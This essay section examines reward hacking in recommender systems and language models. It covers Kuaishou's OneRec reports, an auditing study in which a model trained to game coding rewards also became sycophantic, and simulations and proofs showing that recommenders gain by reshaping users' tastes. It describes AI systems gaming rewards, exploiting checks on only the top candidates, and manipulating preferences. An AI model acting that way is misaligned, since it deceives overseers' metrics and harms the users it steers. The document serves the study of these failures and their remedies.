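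Later work on language models has found the same weakness. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to search for flaws in a fixed reward model. Training this first model to game coding tasks also made it more sycophantic, though it was not directly rewarded for flattery. They trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity and reduce their reward.

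*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* identifies a similar flaw in recommendation. The reward was a conventional recommender's score for each product, which the paper splits into the product's average score across all users and the part specific to the current user. On a catalogue of 7,819 beauty products, the number that appeared first on at least one user's list changed as follows:

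| How the lists were made | Different products in first place |
|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 1,317 |
| After training on the full score | 837 |
| After training on the average part alone | 32 |
| After training on the user-specific part alone | 1,830 |
| Ranking directly by the full score, with no further training | 3,407 |

The reward model could tell users apart, but training favoured the part of its score that did not depend on the user. This barely showed in the usual accuracy test. The share of users whose next product was in their top ten recommendations fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. Among users whose next product was moderately popular, that share fell by about 9–56%, depending on the data and on how the system encoded products.

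### What happened at Kuaishou

The most detailed public evidence from a deployed recommender comes from Kuaishou, whose OneRec system uses a single network to generate recommendations instead of retrieving candidates and then ranking them. *OneRec* (2025) describes the first version, in which a reward model scored whole sessions to select pairs for preference training. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later reward model, the P-Score, which a network learns from clicks, likes, viewing and other reactions. The P-Score therefore rewards engagement, and engineers still choose how much each reaction counts.

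This reward model helped with that target. When OneRec used it to select among the generated candidates, time in the main app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.4% compared with the old system. Without that selection, time rose by only 0.01% and likes fell by 2.0%.

In separate tests, the engineers used a simpler reward, the predicted chance that a user would view a video. They compared training on candidates from a fixed earlier model with training on candidates from the current policy. The second method produced a predicted reward 5.6% higher, but the live gain in time spent in the app was almost the same, at 1.56% compared with 1.51% for the first. The engineers attribute this to a poor definition of the reward, "leading to slight reward hacking".

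The new policy still beat the old system on time in the app, so if that was the goal, this wasn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. People viewed almost 14% fewer videos than under the old system, but the reward wasn't the main cause. In a related test, views were already 12.75% lower before reinforcement learning and 15.06% lower after it.

OneRec's engineers found a plainer example of gaming in a different reward. The network identifies each video by a short code, and after reinforcement learning more than half of the codes it generated matched no video, so the engineers added a reward for valid codes. When they checked only the five most likely codes out of 128, those five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five random codes instead, overall validity reached 95%.

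OneRec also showed many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repackage other people's clips. Its developers reduced the P-Score of these videos whenever their share of the feed exceeded a set limit. This cut their exposure by 9.59% with little effect on viewing time.

For the next version, the company replaced the reward model with feedback from real users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that ranks how long someone watched a video against how long the same person watched other videos of similar length. The top quarter of recommendations in each batch count as positive, those that received a "dislike" count as negative, and the rest count as neither. The engineers argue that this avoids reward hacking, and they compared it with the reward model in a live test. The table shows changes in the main app relative to the first OneRec.

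| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |

This is weak evidence that the reward model was being hacked. The two rewards differ by 0.03 percentage points in time spent in the app, which is below the 0.1% threshold for significance in the earlier report. The reward model produced far more likes and comments, as expected from a reward that includes them. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), which describes a search system, also replaces its reward model with direct feedback, on the grounds that such models overfit to a narrow part of the logs.

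Real feedback accurately records how long Ana watched, but it can misrepresent what the video was worth. If she stops the knee video after 90 seconds to try the first exercise, the video probably won't count as a positive example. When Kuaishou let OneRec-V2 handle all the requests from 1% of users, comments in the main app rose by 29%, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7%. The report calls this a critical challenge. The test can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the new network.

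### When the feed changes what people like

A perfect reward model can also lead to a bad result if recommendations change the user. Suppose Ana's varied tastes make her hard to please, so each session earns a reward of 0.5. Gossip fans are more predictable, so their sessions earn 0.9. Turning Ana into a gossip fan would take ten poor sessions that earn 0.2 each. Over 30 sessions, leaving her tastes alone earns 15, while changing them earns 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.9 = 20. A recommender that maximises total reward over 18 or more sessions does better by changing her tastes, even if every reward correctly measures how much she liked the session at the time.

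Carroll and colleagues built this incentive into their simulation of drifting tastes by making users with certain tastes choose more consistently, so that a recommender could get more reward from them. The table gives each recommender's results on each of the researchers' three standards. The penalised recommenders were trained on all three, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
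|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks only at the next choice, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Looks further ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, looking ahead raised the value of users' choices by 31% under their new tastes, and made those choices worthless under their old ones. The recommender had moved most users towards the same small range of tastes. The penalty largely prevented this shift but reduced the value under current tastes by 30%, which the researchers describe as a slight loss.

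The penalised recommenders were bound to do well on the three standards combined because they were trained on them. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive can have an effect and that a penalty can counter it, but it doesn't measure how strong the incentive is on a real service. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

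Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove that in a simple class of cases, a policy with a long enough planning horizon will change someone's preferences if the average reward afterwards is higher. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create another. Clickbait brings reward immediately, and the distrust it causes appears only later, so a recommender with a short horizon keeps showing it.

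A recommender may change users' tastes even when it has no incentive to do so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed although its recommendations change them. The algorithm still learns what the population likes under some conditions, but it can polarise users if it mostly repeats recommendations that have worked and rarely tries others.

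### Which version of the user should count?

If Ana's preferences change, engineers have to decide which version of them the reward model should match. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers and find that each one fails in some case. In one of their examples, Bob would rate a conspiracy video at −100. Watching it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate such videos at +100.

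If we count Bob's preferences at each moment, roughly as a recommender does when it adds up engagement over time, converting him becomes worthwhile within three videos. Counting only his later preferences is worse, because his original preferences are ignored and a single video is enough to make the conversion worthwhile.

Counting Bob's **earlier preferences** protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a believer when engineers fit the reward model, the recommender will try to keep him one and draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Counting earlier preferences can also make people miserable. Derek, a character the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A recommender that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

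The remaining candidate is **a considered version** of the user, who has thought the matter over. Long-term utility is defined this way, and the definition is appealing in Ana's case because after a year she knows whether the knee exercises helped. But somebody has to decide which state of mind counts as considered. If a year of using a feed has made her a gossip fan, she may sincerely endorse the gossip when she reflects on it. Asking her before she starts avoids this problem, but she would then be judging a life she hasn't yet lived, as Derek did.

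Carroll, Foote and colleagues also show that we can't answer the question from the numbers alone. Ana might rate her first session of strength training at −100 and later ones at +100. The mathematics would be the same as in Bob's case, but many people would welcome the change.

Another option is to require that every version of the user prefers having the recommender to having none. The knee video would probably pass, because Ana would want less pain whatever else she came to like. For Bob, however, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The researchers think such caution is unavoidable unless someone judges which influence is legitimate.

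### What the remedies cost

Staying close to the existing policy gives up some of the possible improvement. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, the χ² penalty on states and choices achieved 84% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Staying close also preserves the old policy's faults. If Ana's current feed is moreish, a policy that stays close to it will be moreish too.

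The penalty can make performance worse. Laidlaw and colleagues and Tien and colleagues both used an extra network to estimate how far the policy had strayed. When Tien and colleagues tested a KL penalty, the policy exploited that network's errors as well, and performed worse than with no penalty. For language models, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) argues that engineers who use such a penalty should also adjust the learned reward to allow for it, because the original reward is no longer the best one to train on.

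Refreshing the reward model means collecting new judgements on what the new policy shows, whereas PrefRec's fine-tuning reuses the old comparisons. The best evidence that refreshing helps comes from OneRec-V2, though it concerns direct feedback. When the model was trained on feedback about the old system's recommendations, watch time in the main app rose by 1.05%, but video views fell by 0.90% and comments by 4.98%. When training included feedback on OneRec's own recommendations, watch time rose by 0.65%, views by 0.72% and comments by 6.39%.

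The drawback is that some users must see the bad recommendations before anyone can correct them. Clicks arrive within minutes, but Kuaishou gets fewer than one survey answer per 10,000 views, and a judgement about Ana's knee takes months. Refreshing also can't undo a change in tastes, because once Bob believes in conspiracies, he will choose more conspiracy content in new comparisons.

Combining signals makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting one of them, but only if the signals have different faults. Kuaishou's combination of a reward model and user feedback gave a reasonable balance between time in the app and likes, but both were forms of engagement, so neither could correct the other's error on the knee video. A survey score might correct it, but engineers would then have to choose how much weight to give the survey relative to watch time, a problem reward models were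 partly meant to solve.

Engineers can also correct a flaw once they know about it, as Kuaishou did with content farms. Subtracting each product's average score from the reward raised the number of beauty products ranked first from 837 to 1,830. But the average may partly reflect quality. If one video explains knee exercises better than the others for everybody, subtracting its average removes much of its advantage.

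Penalising changes in taste requires a model of how tastes develop and lead to choices, but a platform can check only the model's predictions about choices. The penalty also discourages every unfamiliar change. A recommender that stays near Ana's original tastes won't turn her into a gossip fan, but it may never show her enough exercise videos for her to discover that she enjoys them.
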